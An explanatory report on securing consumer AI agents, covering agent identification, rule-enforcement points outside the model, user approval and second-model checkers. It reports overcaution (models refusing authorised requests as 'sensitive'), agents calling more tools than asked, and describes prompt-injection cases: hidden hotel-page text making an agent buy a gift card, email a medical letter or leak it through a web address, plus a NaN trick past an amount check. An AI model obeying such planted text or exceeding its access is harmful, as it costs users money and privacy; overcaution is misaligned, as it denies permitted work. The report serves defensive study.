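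This reply is more persuasive for banks than for shops. Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Customers can also usually cancel or return a bad purchase. A commercial motive doesn't prove that a security concern is false, but it is a reason to ask for conditions that any agent could meet, including the service's own. A bank that offers read-only access has a better case than a shop that gives outside agents no access.

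### What open-banking law gives the customer

Open-banking law limits a bank's discretion by giving customers a right to share their account data with other companies. In the United States, this right comes from section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it in October 2024. The rule would require banks to share a customer's data with another provider for free when the customer asks, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Enjoined from Enforcing Personal Financial Data Rights Rule 1033*. One purpose was to reduce password sharing, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*.

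On 29 October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky suspended the rule's compliance dates and barred the CFPB from enforcing it during a review, according to the bureau's *Personal financial data rights*. When the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026, the rule existed "on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon* reports that the CFPB told the court it would issue an interim rule, but on 8 June 2026 Banq's *Section 1033 Status Tracker* still listed the 2024 rule as blocked and under revision.

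Fees are a large part of the argument. The CFPB began rewriting its 2024 open banking rule after JPMorgan and other banks started charging for access to data, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, defended the rule in court largely because it banned such charges. If banks can set any price, they can keep agents out without formally refusing them.

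Even if it were in force, the American rule would mostly support what the banks already offer. It covers access to data, so it would help an agent read a balance but would not entitle it to start a transfer through the bank.

The European Union's counterpart, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), goes further. It has applied since 2018 and covers both reading payment accounts and starting payments from them. A national regulator must first license or register a company, which can then use an account with the customer's consent and without a contract with the bank. The bank can refuse only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025, but PSD2 remains the law until the replacement applies.

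Under PSD2, the regulator decides which companies are fit to enter, the customer decides which of them to use, and the bank can refuse access in an emergency. An agent that merely holds the patient's password has no right to enter, but a licensed company could build one that does. This seems to suit agents better than leaving the whole decision to either the bank or the customer, because it separates the safety check from the bank's commercial interests. Its weakness is that PSD2 would not get the patient's agent into the hotel's website or the hospital's records.

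### Signed web requests

The service has to know that an agent is present, no matter who decides whether to admit it. The older methods depend on honesty. Software can put any name in its user-agent string. A website can also list the bots it wants to keep out in a robots.txt file, as Amazon did with several of OpenAI's. But according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, the file is not legally binding and bots can ignore it.

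A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures, published in 2024, defines how to attach one to a web request. Web Bot Auth, a proposal built on that standard, uses it to identify bots and agents:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time. It signs this text with the private key.
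3. The software sends the signature with the request, along with a label for the key and a list of the parts it signed.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the server applies the hotel's policy for that company's agents.

Because the signed text names the site, an attacker who copies the signature from a request to the hotel cannot use it at the bank. The signature also expires, which limits its reuse at the hotel. Visa's protocol for shopping agents uses the same kind of signature.

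A signed request identifies the company behind an agent but not the customer it is acting for. For that, a bank would also need an access token that the customer had approved for this particular agent. The two together would help with the banks' problem, in which everyone arrives with the correct password:

| Who is acting | What a signed request shows | What a token for that agent adds |
|---|---|---|
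| The customer | Nothing, as ordinary browsers don't sign | Nothing |
| An agent the customer sent | Which company runs it | The customer agreed to this kind of access |
| A thief using their own software | Nothing, so the thief can pose as the customer | Nothing |
| A thief who gives the password to a well-known agent | Which company runs it, which may look reassuring | The bank can refuse unless the thief also gets through its approval step |
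| A hijacked agent | Which company runs it | The customer agreed to this kind of access, but not to this action |

A missing signature therefore doesn't prove that a person is present, so a bank still needs its ordinary defences against stolen passwords. As with mandates, a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is doing what its user wants. Signatures do make it practical to give each company's agents different limits, and to suspend one company's agents after an attack without locking out the rest.

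Whether companies sign their agents' requests will depend on how services treat signed agents. If Amazon uses signatures only to block outside agents, the makers of those agents have a strong reason to have them imitate human customers instead. A bank could avoid this by giving signed agents access that unsigned ones don't get, such as read-only access without a password. If Perplexity had signed the Assistant's requests, Amazon could have blocked it reliably from the first day, but the two companies would still have disagreed about whether Amazon had the right to.

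## Fixed rules that check every action outside the model

A hotel that recognises the patient's agent still can't tell whether the patient wanted a booking or text hidden on a web page prompted it. Supporters of fixed rules want ordinary software to check each request before it reaches the hotel. The model may propose any action, but the software decides whether it goes ahead, using rules that hidden text can't change. The model's own judgement may well stop most attacks, but supporters think it should never be the final check.

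Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that rules should be enforced outside the model, because hidden text can make a model ignore limits that it enforces on itself. They work at Redpanda, a data company that already runs a fuller version of the system they propose, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But other researchers have tested whether hidden text can have this effect on models.

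### How well models respect stated authority

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of office tasks. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. The agent should send the list if a label from the software shows that a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if the label shows an unverified outsider. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always refuses scores zero.

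The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without labels, the two halves of each pair looked the same, so the 5.8% of pairs that the models passed were due to random variation. In 55% of pairs, they carried out both requests. With a source label and a list of the user's permissions, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, and passed 49% of pairs.

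The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others refused nearly all unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. In a second set of tasks based in a hospital, the average pass rate was between 39% and 64%, depending on the kind of test.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores describe only the models available in spring 2026. The condition without labels still matters because it mimics how some real software works. Siu and colleagues read the code of four open-source systems in the OpenClaw family and found that none reliably gives the model information about who sent a message or what that person may do. Without that information, even a stronger model can't respect the limits on what the sender may do.

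### Allowing a tool and allowing a call

A model acts by producing a tool call, which contains a tool's name, such as "pay", and some arguments, such as "the airline" and "$310". The enforcement point checks this call against rules that the model can't edit.

The simplest kind of rule lists the tools an agent may use. A rule such as "may pay" would allow the $500 gift card purchase, just as a broad scope would. Limiting the payee and amount, as in "may pay this airline up to $330", would block it. Checking only the format of the arguments wouldn't, because the gift card seller's account number has a valid format too.

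*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, which LangChain ran against a mock payment system.

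Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic calls the gap a design choice, not a vulnerability. He didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more. But the default matters if developers assume someone else has dealt with the problem. It matters more for cheap models, which attempted the unauthorised call 60% of the time on average in his related tests, compared with 19% for the most capable models.

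His own enforcement point, ScopeGate, goes through these steps:

1. Refuse any tool that isn't on the list.
2. Refuse if a restricted argument, such as the payee, isn't one of the permitted values.
3. For payments, refuse unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Refuse an action with side effects if it lacks a unique key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request.
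5. Allow the call only if it has passed every check, and refuse if the checking software itself hits an error.

The third step is worded as it is because an early version checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling. That let through the value NaN ("not a number"), which is never greater than any number. The corrected version refused all 48 bypasses he had prepared. It also refused 29 attempts by an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. He wrote both the tool and the tests, so these results are fairly weak evidence about what a determined outsider could do.

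*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists other things to check and limit besides arguments: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Millstone and colleagues limit returned data by deleting records or fields before the model reads them. The patient's agent needs the date and address from the appointment letter, but not the diagnosis.

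### Where the rules come from

A shop can set its refund limit once, but a general-purpose agent needs different rules for each task. The main designs differ mostly in how they get these rules.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, works out the steps of a task from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extracting the control flow (which steps happen, and when) and the data flow (which result goes into which step) from the request. For the hospital trip, the steps would include reading the letter, taking the date from it, finding a flight for that date and booking it. A web page can later supply a price, but it can't add a step that buys a gift card. CaMeL also tags individual pieces of data with limits on what the agent may do with them.

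However, a developer has to rebuild the agent around this design, and the agent does worse on some tasks. If the letter contains the instruction "please complete the form on our website first", the agent can't simply add that step, because the letter arrived after the plan was fixed. *Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 design for coding agents, is more flexible. Before the model sees the project's files or any tool output, the software sets a limit on what the whole task may do, and sub-agents can receive only authority that falls within that limit.

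Progent uses written rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool under set conditions on the arguments. The software applies the "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, then checks whether the new rules allow only calls that the old rules already allowed. If so, the new rules take effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

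Suppose the first draft of the rules lets the agent book a flight on any date. Once the agent has read the letter, the drafting model can narrow this to 2 and 4 December without approval. If hidden text later causes the model to add a gift card seller, the solver will detect that the new rules are wider and hold the change for approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of proposed changes widened the rules.

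*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Its software treats scopes that unlock more tools as more sensitive, then calculates the least sensitive set that covers every call in the agent's plan. The user approves any scope they haven't already granted, much as they would on a phone. The calculation is worth doing because commercial models that chose the permissions themselves found the best set only 70% to 83% of the time, and open models only 20% to 34%.

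MiniScope needs no new rules, but it inherits the faults of existing scopes, so an agent with "send email" can still write to anyone. The agent also writes the plan, so a hijacked agent could include the gift card and leave the patient to notice. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says MiniScope does not discuss. If a hospital offers "read calendar" and "read letters", either would give the agent the date and neither includes the other, but the patient may care a good deal which one the software picks.

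*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and no program can waive it. Someone labels each agent, tool and database in advance. While the agent works, the software records which of them pass information to which others, and the policy determines which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. A policy could, for example, block every path from a tool labelled "health record" to one labelled "sends outside". Nobody has to write new rules for the hospital trip. But the policy can't distinguish between two hotels with the same label, even if the patient wants only one of them.

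### The hospital trip, call by call

A workable set of rules for the running example combines parts of several of these designs. Suppose the patient has chosen two airlines and three hotels. The agent starts with only the first rule. After the agent reads the letter and before it opens any hotel's page, the patient confirms the dates and the other rules take effect.

| Rule | The agent may | Conditions |
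|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the appointment letter | This letter only, and the model receives just the date, time and address |
| 2 | Open web pages | Only on the sites of the chosen airlines and hotels |
| 3 | Book a flight | One return ticket with a chosen airline, out on 2 December and back on 4 December |
| 4 | Book a room | One room at a chosen hotel for the nights of 2 and 3 December, with no free-text message |
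| 5 | Pay | One payment for each booking made under rules 3 and 4, up to $330 for the flight and $270 for the hotel |

The enforcement point refuses everything else. One of the hotel pages contains the hidden instructions to buy a gift card and email the letter, and the agent obeys both:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the appointment letter | Allow | Rule 1 |
| Open the hotel's page | Allow | Rule 2, so the hidden text reaches the model |
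| Pay a gift card seller $500 | Refuse | Rule 5 requires a booking, and there isn't one |
| Email the letter to a stranger | Refuse | No rule allows email |
| Book the flight for 2 and 4 December | Allow | Rule 3 |
| Pay the airline $310 | Allow | Rule 5 |
| Book the room for 2 and 3 December | Allow | Rule 4 |
| Pay the hotel $240 | Allow | Rule 5 |
| Pay the hotel $240 again | Refuse | Rule 5 allows one payment for each booking |

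The patient gets the trip for $550, even though the agent was hijacked halfway through. The rules also block the purchase of the $250 gift card from a chosen hotel, because the agent can pay only for a booking and has no call that books a gift card. Under the payment mandate, the hotel had to catch that purchase.

An attacker who knew the rules could instead use hidden text to tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site, with the contents of the letter in the web address. This would send the attacker the contents just as an email would. Rule 2 blocks this because the site isn't on the list. But the same trick would work with the hotel's site, since rule 2 allows any page there. The hotel would then learn the date, time and address of the appointment, though not the diagnosis, which rule 1 kept from the model. For some clinics, the address alone would reveal a lot about the diagnosis.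 Preventing this would require information-flow control on the letter's contents.

### What the tests found

Most researchers in this area use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, workplace tasks and Slack messages, then plants hostile instructions, such as to make an unauthorised payment, in what the tools return. The travel tasks involve finding and reserving flights, restaurants and rental cars, so they are fairly close to the patient's errand.

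Shi and colleagues found that attacks across all four areas succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o agent, and that Progent cut this to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The 39.9% figure is now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

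The 1.0% result is due to the model that drafted the rules, because the solver's check blocked nothing in that test. The researchers had set Progent to approve every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The model's first draft alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first draft and each widening, no attack succeeded.

Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Two quite different designs have therefore cut successful attacks to nearly zero without making the agent useless, though results on a fixed set of attacks don't show that new ones would fail.

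*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) takes a more experimental approach to least privilege. The system runs a task in a sandbox, removes a tool and checks whether the agent can still finish. It defines a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, which can differ a lot from how often agents use the tool. When agents investigated a failed software release, 31% of runs used terminal commands, but removing the terminal made no measurable difference because the agents read the logs another way. Removing the tool that read files from cloud storage cut success from 93% to 5%.

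PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role the tools it needs. It measures the remaining danger as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after compromising one permitted tool. High-risk tools are those that can send data out or do something irreversible. The measure assumes that the attacker starts from the permitted tool most useful to them and can follow any route by which one tool's output could feed into another.

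| Design | Tasks completed | High-risk tools within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 100% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 15.9% |

These figures cover 325 tasks from three benchmarks and are averaged across four models, all from 2024. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks under PRISM, but the difference was not statistically significant, so most of the access that agents normally get did not help the user on these tasks.

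However, the measure counts tools, not money or records. PRISM decides only whether an agent gets "pay". The hospital trip needs "pay", so PRISM would leave it in place, and the gift card would go through. Results on AgentDojo's 486 attack cases fit this. The share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%, and most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed the power to change something. Luo and colleagues say that PRISM can be combined with checks on each call, and the patient would need both.

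In the same test, Progent's figure was 20.5%, far above the 1.0% its designers reported. The first figure covers any high-risk action, while the second covers only attacks that achieved their goal. Luo and colleagues also wrote Progent's rules from templates for each type of task, instead of having a model draft them for each request. Because a rule system's performance depends on its rules, the comparison probably reflects the templates more than Progent itself.

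### Agents that do more than they were asked

All of those tests involve an attacker, and Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) provides evidence against that assumption. The study gave seven models ordinary requests in eight areas, with six tools in each, and compared the tools the models called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request.

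Every model called more tools than necessary, averaging between 1.18 and 2.39 times the number needed. The model with the lowest average also left out tools it needed. Across models, the average was 1.86 for banking, 1.83 for travel and 1.53 for health care. The wording of requests had the largest effect. Models made almost exactly the calls they needed when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many as necessary when the same requests were vague.

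The researchers explain this with a simple decision model. An agent should call a tool if the probability that the user needs it exceeds *c*₊/(*c*₋ + *c*₊), where *c*₊ is how bad an unnecessary call is and *c*₋ is how bad it is to miss a necessary one. If a missed call seems four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, and the agent will fetch a medical record it thinks has only a one in four chance of being useful. They offer this as a way to organise the results and don't claim it describes what happens inside the models.

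The benchmark uses a strict standard for which calls are necessary. For "Give me an update on my finances", only the current account balance counts, though plenty of people would want more. But people who were asked about a sample of the extra calls judged 71% of them unwanted, and 64% even when the request was vague. The extra calls in this benchmark read private data and don't spend money, so a budget would not have stopped any of them.

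Permission lists did help. When the prompt listed exactly the tools the task needed, the models stopped using unnecessary tools and still used about 95% of the necessary ones. But when the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for permission design, because a list that only roughly matches the task loses most of the benefit, even without an attacker.

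Asking models to limit their own tool calls worked less well. Asking them to justify each planned call made them call slightly more tools. Making them delete the calls they couldn't justify reduced unnecessary calls, but they also dropped some that the task needed.

### Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong?

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a rule may come from a model's output at any stage, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to catch it. This requirement is practical for a shop, which knows its own payout accounts, but much less so for a patient, who won't write a new policy for every trip and has no administrator to do it.

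Shi and colleagues reply that their drafting model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools when it writes the first rules, so it has no hostile text to obey. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the danger comes later, when the model updates the rules after reading tool results that an attacker may have written. The solver addresses this objection as long as whoever approves the wider rules pays attention. Shi and colleagues concede that an attack can still get through if the user approves the wrong change or makes an ambiguous request.

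Models can also make ordinary mistakes when they write the rules. MiniScope's tests suggest that models are mediocre at choosing the smallest set of permissions, while Progent's suggest that they write rules good enough to stop nearly all attacks. Both can be true, because a rule that is slightly too broad fails the first test but may still block every attack in a benchmark. The results from OverAct suggest that such a rule will still have some downside for the user, because the agent will use the extra access.

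A precise rule can also be wrong. If the agent misreads the appointment date and the patient confirms it without checking carefully, the enforcement point will allow a booking for the wrong week and block one for the right week. No check on the calls will catch this mistake, because the calls match the rules.

Millstone and colleagues divide the work to contain such errors. Whoever is responsible for the data imposes limits, and rules for a particular agent can only tighten them. A hospital could decide that no outside agent receives diagnoses, and a bank could cap what an agent pays to a new payee in a day. A model could then draft the rules for one trip within those limits. A bad draft would still do harm, but less. This seems better for consumers than either extreme, although it relies on hospitals and banks to set sensible limits for people they know little about. It also gives them another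 way to keep out agents that compete with their own.

### Refusing things that should go ahead

Strict rules make agents less useful as well as safer. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Failures fell from 57.6% for agents restrained only by prompts to 0.2% with the enforcement point, but the share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

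They reply that many of the lost successes weren't worth having, because the agent had completed the task by reading or doing something it shouldn't have. When they counted only useful completions without a violation, the enforcement point raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. That is a fair answer for a company protecting its records, but a patient whose agent gives up the night before an appointment may disagree, particularly if the rule that stopped it was a mistake. The rate of wrongful refusals also depends heavily on the rules, as the much smaller losses under PRISM and SEAgent show.

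An external check can block unauthorised actions, but it can't make a model carry out authorised ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that a flawless check that blocked every unauthorised request in their benchmark would raise the share of pairs that models pass from 49% to 63%. The models would still fail the other 37% because they didn't complete requests they had permission to carry out, often on the grounds that the material looked sensitive. Telling models that such a check exists and that they needn't guard everything themselves might help, but in this benchmark the extra information about permissions barely changed how many authorised requests they completed.

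The benchmark also shows that it is easy to check whether a user may take an action, because software can look up the answer in a list. It is harder to check whether the request came from someone the user trusts, because the software has to know which text caused the call, and a list of permissions doesn't record that. The hospital's letter might properly ask the patient to email back a form, and a hotel's page might ask for the same thing. The rules for the trip avoid the problem by banning email altogether, which would be a wrongful refusal if the hospital needed the form.

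### Harm that follows the rules

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the access a task needs, so a false claim that the cheaper rooms have sold out would get past these rules, just as it gets past a mandate. The enforcement point also checks only actions, so no payment rule would stop an agent from telling the patient that the appointment had moved to another day.

Hiding a value from the model also does not guarantee that it stays secret. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value that the model had never received but had reconstructed from other information. In another trial, the agent used the number of rows left after filtering to infer what the software had removed.

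Proponents mostly accept these limits and make a smaller claim. Mellafe Zuvic writes that "containment is not cure". The rules for the trip don't ensure that the patient gets the best room, but they cap the financial loss, as the mandates did, and keep the diagnosis out of the model's reach, whatever is on the hotel's page. The patient can decide whether to accept the remaining risk without predicting how the model will behave.

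### Agents that click

All of these designs need calls with named arguments, but many consumer agents, including Dots, Muse and Doubao, work at least partly through ordinary websites or phone screens. A click sends only a position on the screen, without a payee or an amount, and the same "Confirm" button could buy a room or a gift card.

Shi and colleagues list this among Progent's limitations and suggest future rules that restrict clicks to certain applications or parts of the screen. Such rules would keep an agent out of the patient's banking app but do little on a hotel's checkout page. Millstone and colleagues are stricter, saying that if the software can't translate an action into something the rules cover, a designer must refuse it or control it in some other way.

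For payments, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent click through the hotel's site without giving it a card number. To pay, it would have to call a wallet and state the payee and the amount. The enforcement point could check that call no matter how the agent reached the checkout. Muse's use of one-time card numbers from Link is a step in this direction.

Fixed rules are harder to apply to actions that involve no payment. An agent can send the patient's letter to a stranger through a contact form, or cancel the booking by clicking a button. Anthropic's October 2026 report of unintended actions by Claude on real websites suggests that the risk is real. Some designers have a second model check each click, but then the last safeguard is again a model's judgement. A more reliable fix is for services to offer typed functions, as WeChat's developer mode does. Until the hospital and the hotel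 do the same, an enforcement point can check the patient's payment much more thoroughly than anything else the agent does on their websites.

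## Does asking the user catch bad actions?

Software may be unable to tell whether a click on "Confirm" buys a room or a gift card, but the patient can usually tell by looking at the page. This is the main reason to have a person approve each action that matters. The patient also knows things that aren't in any rule, such as the appointment being in December. Most consumer agents rely on approval to some degree, and WeChat Pay's card for agents requires it for every payment. But approval only works if people read the requests and notice the wrong ones, and the evidence so far suggests they often don't.

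### What a Dot asks about

Users can choose what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts.

Users can also have a Dot ask before it opens each new website. OpenAI advises against always allowing new websites, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A Dot that has to ask would make six requests before booking anything if it looked at two airlines, three hotels and the hospital's portal.

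To sign the Dot in to a website, the user picks a saved login, checks the site's address and approves. The Dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval covers everything it does on that site until then. If the patient approves a login to their email in the morning and hidden text hijacks the Dot in the afternoon, the Dot already has the access it needs to send the appointment letter.

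OpenAI treats some actions as too sensitive for approval alone. The user has to take over to change a password or transfer money. OpenAI designed Dots to ask the user before making a payment or booking. The company says its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Dots, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains the sequence:

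1. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
2. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what they allowed.
3. The payment network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
4. The token pays the business. Neither the business nor the Dot sees the real card details.

A hijacked Dot can't pay without asking the user, because the payment token doesn't exist until the user approves. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent had a weaker safeguard because it relied on training the model to ask. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. Those are good results, but injected text might still stop a model from asking. The tests also didn't measure whether users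 would notice a bad purchase when asked to approve it.

Wallet may not cover every payment. If the hotel's website has the patient's card on file, a Dot signed in there might be able to pay without Wallet.

OpenAI plans to ask users for approval less often. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time. That would make Wallet more like a mandate signed in advance.

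### How people respond to requests

People ignored permission requests long before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that Android phones then showed before installing an app, listing what the app could access. In both a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. But these users had to accept the whole list or give up the app, so ignoring it was partly reasonable. An agent's user has more choice, because they can refuse one payment and still take the trip.

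The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

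An experiment in the same article is more informative. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

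The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and were probably less careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most requests with its automatic check. And a line of code is harder to judge than "Pay $500 to a gift card shop", so people may do much better with payments. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to payments, because it depends more on repetition than on programming.

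People who get too many requests also turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed. An agent that asks about everything can therefore end up with less supervision than one that rarely asks.

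Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they want a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

### What fewer requests could achieve

The number of requests matters because a user stops a bad action only if they read the request and recognise the problem. As an illustration, if users read 20% of requests and spot 80% of the bad ones they read, they catch 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of bad actions. If fewer requests led them to read 90%, they would catch 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

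However, if the system asks less often, some bad actions never produce a request. Under these assumptions, the selective system does better as long as it asks about more than 22% of bad actions (0.16 ÷ 0.72). That is easy to achieve if the designer chooses the requests sensibly.

The first result is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, although the experiment didn't separate reading a request from spotting a bad action in it. The second looks optimistic, because testers early in a session had seen few requests and still caught only about 17%. Reducing the number of requests in one sitting may therefore not be enough. To get near 72%, requests would probably have to be rare over weeks of use and also easy to judge. For example, a hotel request could show the appointment date next to the dates of the stay, so the patient doesn't have to remember it.

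### Who writes the approval screen

Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request is false. Suppose hidden instructions make the agent try to buy a $500 gift card and describe it as a "refundable hotel deposit". If the approval screen shows the agent's description, even a user who reads every word may approve the purchase.

The screen therefore has to come from trusted software outside the model, which can work as follows:

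1. The agent proposes a payment, including the payee and the amount.
2. The enforcement point holds the payment and builds the screen from those details. It takes the payee's name from the payment network's records, not from the agent or the web page.
3. The patient approves in a way the agent can't imitate, such as with a fingerprint.
4. The enforcement point makes exactly that payment. If anything has changed, the approval no longer counts.

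Without the third step, an agent that controls the phone's screen, as Doubao did, could press "approve" itself. Without the fourth, the agent could get approval for the hotel and then switch the payee. AP2 likewise keeps language models out of its approval screen.

ChatGPT Wallet's fingerprint check deals with the third step. The wallet's review screen protects the patient from a Dot that misrepresents the purchase only if the items and total come from the merchant's checkout, not from the Dot.

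An accurate screen can still leave out what the patient needs to know. It would correctly show a $270 room, but not that the hotel had lied about its $240 rooms being sold out. The user may also accept a bad excuse for the terms on the screen, as in Aviv and colleagues' camera test, so the screen should show the original request beside the terms. For an email, the screen should show the recipient and the attachment, because "send travel details" could describe sending the whole appointment letter.

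### Adding a second model

A second AI model can check every action without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to approve a bad action. It also removes what the agent has read, because that material could contain hidden instructions.

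The drawback of this protection is that a checker unable to see the appointment letter couldn't tell that the agent had misread the date.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though this rate is uncertain because the sample is small. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might, for instance, treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, if a patient says "sort out the trip", a checker could treat this as permission to send the hospital's letter to a hotel.

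A second model may also make the same errors as the first, especially if the same company trained both. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but still 10% if they missed the same actions.

Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that people and a model tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The automatic check missed 116 of 1,053. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the check's, but they caught six. Adding routine human approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

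Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how much a second check protects against prompt injection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's check, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so a comparison between the two companies is less certain.

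A second model could be most useful for choosing which actions the user is asked to approve. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions and one harmful one, and a checker has the error rates that Anthropic measured. It would flag about four of the harmless actions and have an 83% chance of flagging the harmful one. The user would get about five requests instead of 1,001, and roughly one in six would involve a harmful action. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it first lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

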